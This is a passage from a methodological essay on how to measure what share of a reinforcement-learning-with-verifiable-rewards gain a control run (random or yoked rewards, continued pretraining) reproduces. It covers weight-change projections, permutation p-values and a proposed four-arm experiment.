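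Lyu counted a comparison only if the lower 95% bound of its reported gain was at least 2 points, and added up the gains before dividing. For OLMo, dividing the summed gains (4.8 by 79.9) gives 6%, whereas averaging the shares of 125% and 5% would give 65%. Including every non-zero gain lowers Lyu's share from 82% to 75%. On the study's other benchmarks, changing the inclusion rule moved the share by 50 points or more, and Lyu declined to quote a share for them.

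The scoring program can also affect a control run's share. On identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains from Lyu's scoring programs differed by a median of 15 points. If random rewards mainly teach a model to box its answers, their share will look high under a program that reads only boxes and much lower under one that reads the text. Researchers who keep the outputs of both runs can check this by rescoring them, without any training. The starting score needs the same care because it is subtracted in both the numerator and the denominator of the share, and Chandak and colleagues argue that many RLVR papers understate it.

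### Shares of a weight change

A weight change has a direction as well as a size. Let **t** be the list of all the weight changes in the target run and **c** the same list for the control. Two natural definitions of the share are

$$\text{size ratio} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}, \qquad \text{projection share} = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}\cos\theta$$

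where θ is the angle between the two changes. Suppose the target change has length 10, the control change has length 8 and their cosine is 0.2. The size ratio is 8/10, or 80%. But the control has moved only 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 units in the target's direction, so the projection share is 16%.

The 16% may be too low, because part of the target's own direction is noise that no second run would repeat. Wu and colleagues, in their study of merging, found that the updates of two RLVR models were nearly perpendicular. By projection, then, even a model trained with correct rewards would reproduce little of another's change. A second target run, **t′**, shows how much is repeatable:

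$$\text{repeat-adjusted share} = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\mathbf{t}'\cdot\mathbf{t}}$$

If each run's change is a systematic component plus independent noise, the noise averages out of both products. The denominator then estimates the squared length of the target's systematic component, and the numerator estimates the dot product of the control's and target's systematic components. If the second target run also has length 10 and its cosine with the first is 0.25, the share is 16/25, or 64%. The same control run reproduces 80%, 16% or 64% of the change, depending on the definition.

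In Altaf's preference experiment, the real update's directions overlapped with the control's by 0.27 and with a second real run's by 0.28. The control therefore reproduced 96% (0.27/0.28) of the overlap between the two real runs, by the same logic as for projections, although overlap is a different measure.

When noise dominates, the denominator is close to zero and the share can vary widely, so both kinds of run need several repeats. The pairs also have to be comparable. If the control used the same question order as **t** but the second target run used a different one, the shared order alone could raise the control's share.

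Two runs can also gain the same number of points by solving different questions. Yan and colleagues found that correct, wrong-answer and random rewards improved results on mostly the same LiveMathBench questions. Counting the newly solved questions that the control and target runs share would extend this check to other tests, again with the overlap between two target runs for comparison.

### Subtracting the control

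Subtracting the control's gain from the target's and crediting the rest to the correct rewards assumes additivity. Drug trials make the same assumption when they subtract the response to a placebo. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* defines additivity to mean that the expected response to a treatment is the expected response to placebo plus the treatment effect, and that neither effect strengthens or weakens the other.

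*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* gives reasons to doubt this. Reviews of ulcer, depression and pain treatments found larger estimated drug effects where placebo responses were smaller. A very large placebo response can leave no room for further improvement from the drug. The same limit applies to RLVR, where a model that reaches 95% with random rewards can gain at most five more percentage points from correct ones.

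In an RLVR experiment, the target's gain is the effect of training alone, plus the effect of the rewards' information, plus any interaction between them. Subtracting the control's gain removes only the first of these. Experimenters can't measure the interaction directly, because they can't give a model the rewards' information without training it.

The Qwen runs suggest that the interaction is real. At step 150, random rewards had added 15.6 points, and about 12.8 of those came from questions on which the model switched to code. Correct rewards had added 28.8 points, but only about 7.2 came from such questions, so the control's gain can't simply be part of the target's. The 13.2-point difference is still a fair estimate of how much better correct rewards worked, but we can't tell from it which 13.2 points of the target's gain depended on correct rewards.

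Subtracting weight changes can produce a more obvious error. In the example with lengths of 10 and 8, the difference **t** − **c** has length √(100 + 64 − 32) ≈ 11.5, which is longer than the target change because the subtraction has added the control's noise to the target's.

### Shares above 100% or below zero

A share above 100% can result from a very small denominator, as in OLMo's early checkpoints. It can also reflect a real difference, as when Goerttler and Obermayer's network changed more under random labels than under true ones. They introduced random labels because a raw CKA value is hard to interpret without another network to compare it with. A control's change can provide that comparison even when it is larger than the target's.

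A negative share means that the two runs moved in opposite directions. By step 150, random rewards had raised Qwen's use of code by 17.0 percentage points, while correct rewards had lowered it by 17.6, so the share is −97%. Ignoring the signs would give 97%, which would wrongly suggest that the two rewards had nearly the same effect.

Even changes of equal size in similar directions can affect a model's performance differently. Ye and colleagues report that the strongest pattern in an RLVR update accounts for most of the reasoning gain, although it doesn't make up most of the update. If this pattern made up 5% of the update's squared size and produced all of the gain, a control that reproduced everything else would match 95% of the squared size but none of the gain.

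Researchers could avoid this problem by calculating the share from the model's scores. They would take the part of the target's weight change that lies along the average direction of the controls' weight changes, add only that part to the starting model, and measure how much of the target's score gain this reproduces. They would also need to add the remaining part on its own, because the two parts may work only in combination.

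### Random text as a control for few-shot prompts

A control can change the conclusion of an experiment that involves no training. Few-shot prompts put worked examples before the question, and some models answer worse with them. A common explanation is that the examples distort the model's activations. If so, models with larger activation shifts should benefit less from the examples. Ovcharov (2026) tested this prediction on a news-classification task in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*. Because the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as ordinary ones, Ovcharov also measured the shift caused by random text of the same length and subtracted it.

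According to the paper's table of results, length accounted for between 11% and 79% of the shift, depending on the model. The raw shift did not correlate significantly with the benefit from examples (correlation 0.20). The part of the shift not explained by length was larger in models that benefited more (correlation 0.65 across ten models, p = 0.043), which is the opposite of what the distortion account predicts.

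The control's effect is smaller than it appears from these two figures, because 0.65 is a rank correlation and 0.20 apparently isn't. The rank correlation for the raw shift, recalculated from the table, is about 0.42. So the control reversed the predicted sign, but it only strengthened a relation that was already positive. The control also relies on subtraction, and Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in grammar and word statistics as well as meaning.

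### Testing against several control runs

With one target run and several control runs, an experimenter can ask how unusual the target is. If it were just another control run, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the exact p-value for this kind of test:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of control runs, and b is the number of those runs with a result at least as extreme as the target's. The smallest possible value is 1/(n+1), which is 0.25 with three controls. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

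Shuffling labels for a small probe takes little enough compute to meet this requirement, far less than 19 RLVR control runs would. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 20 shuffles for each word category they probed, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. To test when a model's output weights reorganize, they used 200 random draws, which allowed p-values as low as 0.005.

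Dividing the budget more evenly helps. With k target runs and n control runs, there are

$$\binom{n+k}{k}$$

ways to choose which runs carry the target label, and the smallest one-sided p-value is one divided by that number. Eight runs split as one target and seven controls can't get below 0.125, but four of each can reach 1/70, or about 0.014.

If the runs form matched pairs, a permutation test can swap condition labels only within each pair. Schulz had eight pairs, all favoring the copy whose rewards depended on its answers, and reported p = 0.0078, the smallest two-sided value possible with eight pairs (2/2⁸).

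With more test questions, you can measure each model's score more precisely, but you still need more training runs to estimate how much the score would vary if the training were repeated.

Testing many layers or features makes false positives likely. With 19 controls and 28 layers, the target would be the most extreme run in 1.4 layers on average even if it were no different from the controls. Ranking each run by its largest deviation across all layers avoids this by turning 28 tests into one. The problem is worse with a feature dictionary, since some crosscoders have as many features as the 30,000 genes in a study described by Phipson and Smyth. With 1,000 permutations per gene, the common shortcut of dividing the number of permuted results at least as extreme as the observed one by the number of permutations would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

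### When the control itself improves the model

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, but such a run is still a null. The null hypothesis is that the information in the rewards makes no difference, not that training leaves the model unchanged, so a random-reward run tests it whether the score rises, falls or stays the same. Similarly, patients often improve on placebo, which is a large part of why trials need one.

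Qwen gained those 21.4 points in the control run, from training without information about the answers, and the run with correct rewards ended 7.7 points higher. The 21.4-point gain is real, since the trained model solves more of the test problems, but it can't be evidence that checking answers was necessary. Mao and colleagues measure gains of this kind as reachability.

The choice of control can matter as much as the choice of formula. In Schulz's first experiment, the yoked twins reproduced 15% of the contingent copies' advantage over the reference copies, while copies that practiced the same answers without those rewards reproduced 88% of it. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the control used.

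### A feasible experiment

A direct test for RLVR could train the same starting model in four ways:

| Training | What a comparison with the row above estimates |
|---|---|
| Correct rewards | |
| Yoked rewards | The link between rewards and the model's own answers |
| Coin-toss rewards | The number and timing of rewards |
| Continued pretraining | Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, compared with ordinary text |

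OLMo2-7B, which hardly responds to spurious rewards, would suit the main experiment. All four kinds of run should use the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. The reinforcement learning runs should also use the same questions and clipping range. The pretraining control could use text from OLMo's published mix, and would need separate checks on the number of tokens and the distance the weights move.

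Recent work on continued pretraining shows that it is practical to use the same settings across runs. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) trained SmolLM2-1.7B from one checkpoint under five conditions, including plain continuation, all on the same schedule of 477 steps and a billion tokens. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) compared its method with training on 50 billion tokens of general web text, using identical hyperparameters. The second study used the same random seed for every run, so its results can't show how much two runs of the same kind would differ.

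In the RLVR experiment, researchers should repeat the whole set of four runs with new seeds and a new question order each time. With six sets, the two-sided p-value for one main comparison between correct and yoked rewards could be as low as 2/2⁶, or 0.031. Six sets would also give 15 pairs of target runs for measuring how repeatable the weight changes are. Researchers should compare each control with the target runs from the other five sets, so that question order doesn't inflate the share.

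A well-equipped academic group could do these runs. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. At that speed, the 18 reinforcement learning runs would take about 18 days on one eight-GPU machine. The six pretraining runs should add less time, because they don't involve generating answers.

Before training, the team should fix the stopping step, the scoring program, the scale for the share and the smallest target gain for which they will report a share. They should also choose the layers and token positions to examine, and run every model on the same stored text. Schulz set the measurement period for the second experiment before generating any of its training data, which ruled out choosing the period that gave the best result.

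A team that can do only two kinds of run should probably keep the runs with correct rewards and yoked rewards. A coin-toss run is simpler to set up, but it doesn't match the number and timing of rewards in the correct-reward run.
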